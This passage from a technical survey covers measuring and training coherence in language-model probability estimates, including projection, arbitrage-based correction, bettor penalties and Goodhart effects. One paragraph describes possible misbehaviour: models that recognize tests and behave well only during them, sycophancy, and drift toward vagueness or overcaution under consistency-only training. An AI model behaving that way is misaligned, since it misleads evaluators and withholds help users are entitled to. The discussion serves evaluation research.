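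Inconsistency can also correlate with error because both are more common on difficult problems, so a model that is inconsistent on a problem may still have answered it correctly. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, gave models seven rewordings of each of 1,000 mathematics problems and measured how often the answers disagreed. Disagreement had an average rank correlation of 0.53 to 0.56 with the share of other models that failed the problem. Among problems that the model itself had solved, the correlation was still 0.42 to 0.55. In one case, Qwen3-8B answered the original problem correctly, but a check for inconsistency would have flagged that answer. The rewordings produced two correct answers, three identical wrong ones and two responses with no readable answer.

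A tester should also check that incoherence provides information beyond the model's confidence. In the study by Li and colleagues, Jev's average negation error was 0.142 when its credence in a statement was between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.018 when it was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. Flagging Jev's incoherent answers would therefore mostly pick out uncertain ones, which a tester could find by asking one question instead of two. Qwen's token probabilities showed no such pattern. The two systems largely agreed on which labels were likely (a rank correlation of 0.87) but not on where the negation check failed (0.18), so difficult texts alone don't explain the violations.

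### Which answer to believe

Potash examined the cases where the two estimates differed by more than 0.5 and found that neither was reliably better. Gemini's direct answer was off by 1.68 on average and its combined one by 1.25. The direct answer was more accurate for Haiku, with average errors of 0.89 and 1.41, and for DeepSeek, with 0.75 and 1.09. DeepSeek's largest errors were in its credences about the unstated fact. GLM's two estimates were equally bad, and GPT and Opus had too few conflicts to compare.

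The samples are small. Gemini's combined estimate was closer to the truth in 16 of its 25 conflicts (64%). Joy used larger samples and also found that the better method depended on the model. Direct answers were better for Jev, and multiplied ones were better for Laya. Using a conflict to improve a model's answer therefore requires testing that model on some problems with known answers. Over all the problems in *Latent Coherence*, the combined estimate was closer to the truth in only 39% to 49% of comparisons.

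Longer reasoning did not prevent conflicts. GPT and Opus were the most coherent and used about 400 and 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used 16,900 and came third. Difficult problems could distort such comparisons by both lengthening the reasoning and increasing the conflict, so Potash also compared the three wordings of the same question. The correlation between reasoning length and the size of the difference ranged from −0.08 to +0.13 across models, and every model's interval included zero.

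One of DeepSeek's mistakes suggests a reason. The question was how likely a battery would be to keep its capacity if it were charged slowly regardless of its production line. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, which is exactly the proportion that kept their capacity among the batteries technicians had chosen to charge slowly. That choice depended on the production line, and the right answer was 0.605. DeepSeek answered every component question correctly, so its arithmetic was sound, but it had misread the main question, and more calculation doesn't correct a misreading. The model also can't see its other conversations, so nothing prompts it to notice a conflict between its answers.

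### Coherence by declining to commit

A model can do well on some coherence checks by saying no to everything. In *Coherence Under Commitment*, Mohammad and Hasan (2026) gave small open models 204 sets of premises, each with a possible conclusion. They asked the models separately whether the premises imply the conclusion and whether they imply its negation. Consistent premises cannot imply both, so the two credences must sum to at most 1. The premises may imply neither, so a model that gives both a credence of 0 still passes.

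Mohammad and Hasan call this sum the commitment score, and count a violation only when it exceeds 1. They also measured how often a model leaned clearly enough to one side to count as having given a verdict:

| Model | Average sum | Average excess over 1 | Cases with a verdict | Accuracy over all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.115 | 0.025 | 7.4% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.674 | 0.166 | 30.9% | 40.2% |
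| Phi-2 | 1.164 | 0.195 | 41.7% | 44.1% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.698 | 0.698 | 79.4% | 34.3% |

Qwen2.5-3B scored best of the four models on violations, but it withheld a verdict more than 90% of the time whether the conclusion was true, false or undecided, so it was not distinguishing the undecided cases from the rest. The larger Qwen model's average violation was 85% lower than the smaller one's, but its accuracy was also slightly lower. TinyLlama answered yes to nearly everything and violated the condition in every case. All the models in the study have 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the results show how the measure can mislead but not how current frontier models behave.

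The check is weak because it sets only an upper limit on the sum of the credences. If the questions were whether the conclusion is true and whether it is false, the credences would have to sum to exactly 1, and an average sum of 0.115 would be a severe violation. A tester can fix the check by adding a third question, whether the premises leave the matter open. Exactly one of the three claims is true, so a model that answers no to all three fails. A model that always answers that the matter is open would still pass, so Mohammad and Hasan recommend reporting how often the model gives a verdict and how accurate those verdicts are, alongside the violations.

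### Ranking models and flagging answers

Coherence could be used to decide which of several models to trust, or which of one model's answers to double-check. Evidence for one use is not evidence for the other. A ranking of models by coherence is based on averages over many questions, and it can match their ranking by accuracy even if, within each model, the incoherent answers are no less accurate than the rest.

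Most of the evidence suggests that coherence can be used to rank models by accuracy, but this depends on the coherence check. Paleka and colleagues found that more coherent models tended to have better Brier scores. In the *Latent Coherence* results above, the average difference and the average error have a rank correlation of 0.79 across the seven models, but Gemini's error was nearly twice GLM's even though the two were equally incoherent.

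Chen and Li compared Jev with Kev, an open model with 4 billion parameters that also assigns probabilities to listed options, and found two cases where the more coherent model was less accurate. The sum of Kev's credences in an event and its negation differed from 1 by 0.51 on average, against 0.09 for Jev, yet Kev was slightly more accurate when asked for the whole distribution. When they asked for the probability of the same event in two formats, Kev's answers differed by only 0.06 and Jev's by 0.19. But Kev's two answers were wrong in the same direction, and its average error was 0.29, against 0.19 for Jev.

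*Latent Coherence* gives the most direct evidence that incoherence can flag inaccurate answers. Gemini's direct answer was off by 1.68 in log-odds on the 25 comparisons with a difference above 0.5, and by 0.41 on the 63 with a difference of at most 0.1. If the right probability is 50%, these errors correspond to answering 84% and 60%. GPT had only two comparisons above 0.5, so there was little to flag, but its average error was still 0.34. As models become more coherent, this check will miss a larger share of their remaining errors.

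In Joy's experiments, the direct and multiplied probabilities disagreed more on wrongly labelled texts than on correctly labelled ones in five of the six combinations of model and data set. For Jev on CLINC150, the average disagreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.374 for wrongly labelled texts and 0.272 for correctly labelled ones, a difference too small to pick out the errors reliably. The exception was Jev on TREC, a set of factual questions, where the averages were 0.130 for wrongly labelled texts and 0.146 for correctly labelled ones.

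A flag is also useful only if acting on it improves results. Chen and Li assumed a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and 0.10 for declining to answer, and kept the half of the problems on which the two formats agreed best. This gave a lower penalty than keeping a random half for Jev and one version of Qwen, but it beat keeping the half on which the model was most confident only for Jev. In every case, declining every problem would have given a lower penalty than answering the selected half.

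### Extrapolating from sizes with known answers

An indexed family lets a tester measure the link between incoherence and error on small problems and then check whether it holds on larger ones. The textile plant problem becomes such a family when n is the number of sources. As long as the sources are careful or careless independently of each other, a computer can find the right probability for a hundred sources almost as easily as for three.

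The tester asks for the probability of closure directly and also works it out from the model's credences about one source, as Potash did. For two estimates of the same probability, Chen and Li give this identity:

average squared error = (half the gap)² + (error of the midpoint)²

The tester can measure the gap at every size without an answer key. The error of the midpoint requires the right probability, so for sizes without one the tester has to predict it. Suppose the results were as follows, with the last row still to be checked:

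| Sources | (Half the gap)² | (Error of midpoint)² | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| 8 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| 16 | 0.004 | 0.018 | 0.022 |
| 32 | 0.008 | 0.054 (predicted) | 0.062 (predicted) |

The part that depends on the midpoint triples each time n doubles, and the prediction continues this trend. Someone who measured only the smallest size and assumed that the error is always three times the visible part would predict 0.024 for 32 sources instead of 0.062.

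The tester should write down the prediction, with a margin of error, before computing the right answers for 32 sources. The check should also extrapolate by as large a factor as the intended use. If the tester wants to go from 16 sources to 64, a fair test is to fit the trend on sizes up to 4 and predict the error at 16.

Larger problems are usually harder, so size alone may predict the error, and a successful prediction of this kind does not show that coherence helped. The tester should make two predictions for each problem at the larger size, one using only the number of sources and the model's confidence, and the other also using the gap. Coherence is useful evidence of accuracy to the extent that the second prediction is more accurate than the first.

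Several things could break the trend beyond the sizes checked:

- The model may change its method. If it weighs the reports one by one up to 20 sources and then falls back on 0.5 for every question, the gap drops to zero just as the error jumps.
- Credences may crowd towards 0 or 1, because more sources often make the evidence decisive. The tester would have to apply Potash's limits on the right probability, 0.1 and 0.9, at every size.
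- Long problems may exhaust the reasoning budget. When Chen and Li limited a small Qwen model to 160 tokens of reasoning, none of its 5,000 replies contained a valid probability.
- A new version of the model may have a different mixture of shared and separate errors, especially if its developer has trained it to be coherent. The tester then has to measure the link again.

Real forecasts differ from these problems in subject as well as size. A computer can generate sources with known error rates, but it can't generate real events such as next year's politics, and the mistakes a model repeats across its answers may differ between the two subjects. The tester can make a partial check by predicting the average Brier score for forecasts with small gaps and for those with large gaps, then comparing both predictions with the actual scores once the outcomes are known.

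## Correcting and training models for coherence

If a model's credences fail a coherence check, a developer can adjust them afterwards or train the model to give better ones. Adjusting the credences can guarantee that the total error falls, but the error on a particular question may still rise.

### Moving credences to the nearest coherent set

Yuan and colleagues give an example in which a forecaster assigns 0.40 to a candidate winning by at least 1% of the vote and 0.50 to the same candidate winning by at least 5%. These credences are in the wrong order. *Projection* replaces them with the coherent credences that require the smallest total squared change, which here means 0.45 for both. This lowers the total squared error however the election turns out:

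| Result | Before projection | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate wins by 5% or more | 0.610 | 0.605 |
| The candidate wins by between 1% and 5% | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| The candidate does neither | 0.410 | 0.405 |

James Joyce proved that for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set improves on it in this way, and a geometric argument shows that projection always finds such a set. Treat the n credences as a point q in n-dimensional space. Each possible combination of true and false is a point w whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. The coherent credences are the weighted averages of the points w, so they form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two coherent points stays inside it.

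Let π be the coherent point nearest to q. At π, the angle between the direction of q and the direction of any w is at least 90°. If it were smaller, a short step from π towards w would stay inside the coherent set and come closer to q, but π is already the nearest point. In a triangle with an angle of at least 90° at π, Pythagoras's theorem becomes an inequality:

|q − w|² ≥ |q − π|² + |π − w|²

If w is what happens, |q − w|² is the total squared error before projection and |π − w|² is the error afterwards. The error therefore falls by at least |q − π|², the squared distance that the credences moved. In the election example, each of the two credences moved by 0.05, so the error falls by at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005.

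Dragonevskiy points out that the same proof works for any convex set that contains all the corner points, so a tester who enforces only the checks on pairs of claims also gets the guarantee. But the tester has to minimize the squared change. Minimizing the largest single change, which is how the arbitrage profit measures distance, can move some credences in the wrong direction.

The guarantee covers the total error across all the questions, but a user may care about only one of them. If the candidate fails to win by even 1%, projection raises the squared error on the 1% question from 0.16 to about 0.20, while the error on the 5% question falls from 0.25 to about 0.20. Yuan and colleagues make the same point with probabilities. If the right credences were 0.40 and 0.30, the forecaster had the 1% question right and projection made it worse. If they were 0.50 and 0.40, projection improved both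 answers. Projection cannot distinguish the two cases because it uses only the forecaster's credences.

A lower squared error also doesn't guarantee more correct answers. Suppose a model gives a true claim 0.6 in one wording and 0.2 in another. Projection changes both to 0.4, which lowers the total squared error from 0.80 to 0.72 but leaves both below 0.5, so both answers are now wrong. Dragonevskiy applied projection to 206 pairs of answers from a small Qwen model. The share of correct answers rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on negation pairs but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs that should have had equal credences.

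### Correcting forecasts with related questions

Paleka and colleagues built a correction of this kind into ArbitrageForecaster, a forecasting system. When a user asks a question, the system generates a logically related one, such as its negation, and gets the base model's forecast for each. It then finds the coherent prices that would earn a trader the largest guaranteed profit against those forecasts, and returns the price for the original question as its forecast.

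In their logarithmic market, the trader's profit equals the improvement in the total logarithmic score, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities given to what happened. The new prices therefore have a better total score than the old ones whatever happens. As with projection, this holds for the set of questions as a whole, but ArbitrageForecaster returns only one of the answers.

The corrected answers can also remain incoherent with each other. Suppose the base model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a rewording and 0.7 to a rewording of the rewording. The system corrects the original to about 0.55 by comparing it with the first rewording, and corrects the first rewording to about 0.65 by comparing it with the second. The two corrected answers still differ by about 0.1. Correcting against negations largely avoids this problem, because the negation of a negation is the original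 question, so both corrections use the same pair.

In tests with GPT-4o mini, ArbitrageForecaster became more consistent on the checks it used, most of all on negation. Feeding it its own output for up to four rounds improved consistency further, but the number of base forecasts needed grows quickly, and four rounds of negation can take 16. Correcting for negation and rewording together improved consistency on both. But the system was not reliably more accurate than the base model, nor more consistent on checks it had not used.

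Yuan and colleagues argue that correcting forecasts well requires knowing the reasoning behind them as well as the numbers. In the election example, one forecast might be based on the party's nomination process and the other on polls and the economy. Someone who reads both explanations can judge which forecast to change.

GPT-5.1 with web search first forecast each question in a set of about seven related ones and wrote down its reasoning. A smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, was then trained to read the whole set and revise the probability for each question. Its training put about equal penalties on the Brier score on the original questions, violations of the consistency checks, and departures from GPT-5.1's forecasts. The 1,587 test questions all came out after the smaller model's release.

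| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of sum checks | Change in violations of ladder order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained reconciler | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Same, without the consistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Same, without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Same, with ten forecasts of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
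| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the numbers consistent, without the reasoning | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The sum checks cover negations and sets of exclusive outcomes. Violations fell by 89% for negations and 90% for sets of outcomes, but the measure squares the errors, so the errors themselves fell by less. The typical error in the sum fell from about 0.22 to 0.07 for a claim and its negation, and from about 0.47 to 0.15 for larger sets of outcomes.

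The reconciler improved both accuracy and coherence, but the coherence doesn't seem to have caused the accuracy. Without the consistency penalty, the Brier score improved by the same amount within the margin of error. Replacing the related questions with repeated forecasts of a single question also made no significant difference to the score. When Yuan and colleagues removed the reasoning, most of the accuracy gain disappeared, and the remaining improvement was about the same as projection's. The consistency penalty did remove many more violations without measurably reducing accuracy, which helps anyone who has to act on several forecasts together.

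The reconciler improved GPT-5.1's Brier score more on the negated questions, from 0.176 to 0.141, than on the originals, from 0.152 to 0.138. Much of the improvement from a consistency correction may therefore be on questions added only to check consistency. Yuan and colleagues add that cost and running time kept them from applying the method to large sets of forecasts.

### Training against a bettor

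In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), Betz and Richardson trained small models from scratch on consistent texts in an artificial language whose sentences only state the order of two objects. The models' credences were still inconsistent after this training. Training each model further on texts it had generated itself gradually made its credences coherent.

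Betz and Richardson mention voting paradoxes as a possible cause of such inconsistency. Suppose three texts put three objects in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Each text is consistent, and A comes before B in two of them, B before C in two, and C before A in two. A model that gives each of these three claims a credence of 2/3 is coherent, but a model that becomes certain of all three is not, because together they make the order circular.

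A simple example shows the incoherence that Dragonevskiy traces to imitating people who disagree. Suppose one author always asserts a claim and another always denies it, and the first author wrote 80% of the formal texts but only 20% of the informal ones. A model that predicts these texts perfectly gives the claim 0.8 in a formal context and 0.2 in an informal one. A bettor can then buy half a ticket at a price of 0.2 per ticket and sell half a ticket at 0.8 per ticket, for a sure profit of 0.3. Training on more of the same text won't remove the incoherence, because the model already predicts that text perfectly. Dragonevskiy proposes a training penalty that compares answers to the same question across contexts.

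In the first training experiment, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained to answer questions about real facts, with a penalty equal to the profit a bettor could make from its inconsistent credences. The bettor could bet on a claim and its negation, or on the same claim asked as a Russian yes-or-no question and an English true-or-false one. The median profit on negation fell from 0.237 to 0.003. But in two of the four runs, the model got only about half of the multi-step comparison questions right, no better than guessing. Dragonevskiy found that the model sometimes collapsed to giving 0.5 for everything, and sometimes to extreme credences that agreed with each other but were no longer related to the truth.

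This can happen because the bettor's penalty contains no information about which claims are true. In the next experiment, Dragonevskiy added an *anchor*, a Brier penalty on those of the bettor's claims whose truth was known. Claims about invented objects had no anchor, since 0.5 is a reasonable answer to them. A later experiment tested the anchor without the bettor. These are the averages over the runs:

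| Measure | Before training | Facts only | Bettor, no anchor | Anchor, no bettor | Bettor and anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit on negation | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.003 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
| Mean profit between formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.043 | 0.137 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 78.9% | not given | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on multi-step comparisons | 73.0% | 94.0% | 70.4% | not given | 91.4% |

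With both the bettor and the anchor, eight of ten runs met the stability standard Dragonevskiy had set in advance, and one of the other two narrowly missed it. The anchor probably explains much of this stability, but the bettor's penalty was also weaker in the main runs, and every run in the second experiment kept its best intermediate version instead of its last. Four further runs with the anchor and the original penalty did not collapse, so the weaker penalty was not essential.

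The last two columns show the bettor's effect. The anchor alone did not improve agreement between formats, but it did reduce incoherence on negation, as expected, because it directly taught the model the right answer to each negated claim. Even the best version got 15% of the new facts wrong, although a typical negation pair was almost perfectly coherent.

The results with other models were mostly similar. In Phi-3.5-mini, a model from another family, the median profit on negation fell to nearly zero, but the mean fell only from 0.221 to 0.076, so a minority of pairs must still have been badly incoherent. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on facts fell to 51% in one of four runs. Four more runs with adjusted penalties were stable, but that is too few to show that the adjustment fixed the problem.

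Dragonevskiy also replaced the programmed bettor with a small network that had to learn which bets were worth making. In each round it divided its stake among four genuine bets and four decoys that could not guarantee a profit. The network learned to put about 75% of its stake on the genuine bets, up from 50%. The resulting model was about as coherent as before, but its accuracy on multi-step comparisons was only 73.5%. A learned bettor could be useful in ordinary text, where nobody has listed the logical relations in advance, but Dragonevskiy has tested it only on questions built from templates.

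### From small checks to larger ones

Training can enforce only a limited number of relations, so its value for an indexed family depends on whether improvements on small checks extend to larger ones. Dragonevskiy predicted that training on bets about two claims would improve coherence on new examples of the same checks, but not on checks that need three claims.

Training with the first version of the penalty barely changed the average profit on conjunctions, which involve three claims (0.070 before, 0.069 after). Transitive comparisons also involve three claims, but there the average profit fell from 0.0036 to 0.0015 in the second experiment, while training on facts alone raised it to 0.020. Dragonevskiy suggests that the benefit depends on the words in the questions rather than the form of the check, because the model had trained on negations and rewordings of the same comparisons. The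 improvement over the untrained model is only about a fifth of a cent per dollar staked, and the anchor may explain part of it, since the test of the anchor alone covered only negation and agreement between formats.

Such training can carry over only so far, because errors in small checks can add up. Suppose n cells cover every possibility, and the model also gives its credence that the outcome is in the first two cells, the first three, and so on. The credence in the first three cells must equal the credence in the first two plus the credence in the third. If every check of this kind holds exactly, all n credences sum to 1. But if training leaves an error of up to 0.01 in each of the n − 1 checks, the total can be off by 0.09 for ten cells and by 0.99 for a hundred. To keep the total equally accurate as n grows, the error allowed in each check has to shrink roughly as 1/n.

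For other families, small checks can't help. In the loops of "differs from" statements, a bettor who cannot trade on the whole loop at once makes no profit, so the penalty is zero and training corrects nothing.

Noh and colleagues trained image models to give a merged option such as "upper left or bottom right" the sum of the probabilities of its parts. They mixed the untrained model's distribution over the original options with the correct label, then summed the resulting probabilities to set the target for every regrouped version of the question. For the smallest model, the average distance between the answer to a regrouped question and the matching sums fell from 14.8 to 5.8 percentage points. The distance fell and accuracy rose at all five model sizes. Ordinary training on the correct labels also raised accuracy but increased the distance to 19.3 points, because it made the model more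 confident in each answer separately.

The improvement mostly carried over to new wordings. The distance was 6.6 to 7.0 points when the merged option began with phrases like "one of" or "any of", and 11.7 points when a slash replaced the word "or". When Noh and colleagues left the correct labels out of the target, accuracy still rose from 60.8% to 64.3%. Coherence training may therefore improve accuracy without an answer key, although the accuracy figure includes the regrouped questions, which the training was designed to fix. Every original question had between three and six options, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with longer lists.

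### Looking for the truth through consistency

Some methods use consistency to find out which claims a model internally represents as true. In 2022, Collin Burns and others proposed contrast-consistent search, which trains a small classifier on the model's internal activity. The classifier assigns a number p to a claim and a number p′ to its negation, and the training minimizes

(p + p′ − 1)² + min(p, p′)²

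The squared sum is the negation check. The other term is 0 only if one of the two numbers is 0, which stops the classifier from giving 0.5 to everything.

Both terms are zero for a classifier that gives every true claim 1 and every false claim 0, but also for one that does the reverse. They are also zero for a classifier that tracks any other feature that flips between a claim and its negation. For example, if a character in the prompt has an opinion on each claim, a classifier that reports the character's opinion gets a perfect score. Farquhar and colleagues found this weakness in such methods.

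Internal coherence maximization, from 2025, works with labels instead of internal activity. It searches for a set of true-or-false labels in which the model can predict each label from the others and no two labels contradict each other. This requires more than a negation check does, because the labels have to follow a pattern the model recognizes across many examples. But the score still doesn't measure whether the labels are true, so labels that follow a popular misconception could score well if the model recognizes that pattern. As with Dragonevskiy's bettor, ruling this out requires some known answers.

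### The case for training on consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train for consistency because many faults are invisible in a single answer. A sycophantic model, for example, changes its answer to match the user's opinion. Each reply may look reasonable, and the fault appears only when someone compares replies to users with different opinions. Ordinary training scores each reply separately, and Pres and colleagues propose also scoring groups of related replies. They point out that judging whether two answers agree is often easier than finding the right one.

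Pres and colleagues don't recommend optimizing consistency alone, because a model could avoid contradictions by becoming vague or overcautious. They suggest combining consistency training with ordinary training for helpful answers, or limiting how far the model may move from its earlier behavior. They also cite an experiment in which consistency training made some specially prepared models more sycophantic. Strong pressure to behave consistently everywhere could also lead a model to form a stable picture of itself, which might help it recognize tests and behave well only during them. Pres and colleagues reply that deception is harder to sustain when the checks cover many situations, but they still want separate tests for it.

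For credences, Andrews makes the more specific proposal of using the arbitrage profit itself as a training penalty. Because this one number covers every coherence check on the answers, developers don't have to choose between checks. A computer can generate large numbers of questions with known logical relations. Andrews also suggests having a second model look for questions likely to expose violations and asking each question in several wordings.

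Coherent forecasts can still be poor, so Andrews describes the penalty's role as "measurement and regularization, not a standalone objective". Here, regularization means adding the penalty to the main training objective as a secondary term.

### When a check stops being evidence

Training a model on the same checks used to evaluate it can make those checks less useful for evaluation. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained to be consistent could score well on consistency without forecasting better, as ArbitrageForecaster did. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to lose its value once people make it a target.

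Suppose 80% of accurate forecasters and 30% of inaccurate ones pass a check. Passing then multiplies the odds that a forecaster is accurate by 80/30, or about 2.7. If training on the check raises the pass rates to 98% and 95%, passing multiplies the odds by only 1.03. A failure still proves that at least one credence is wrong. Projection removes even this information, because projected credences pass every enforced check. Anyone who uses projection should keep the original credences and record how far it moved them.

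Paleka and colleagues suggest having an adversary generate checks that the model is likely to fail, which makes it harder for the model to learn a fixed set of checks. A developer can also keep some checks out of training. For an indexed family, these should include larger sizes and different relations, not just new examples of those used in training. If the model trains on negations and on ladders of up to four steps, the test could use 16-step ladders and the product rule.
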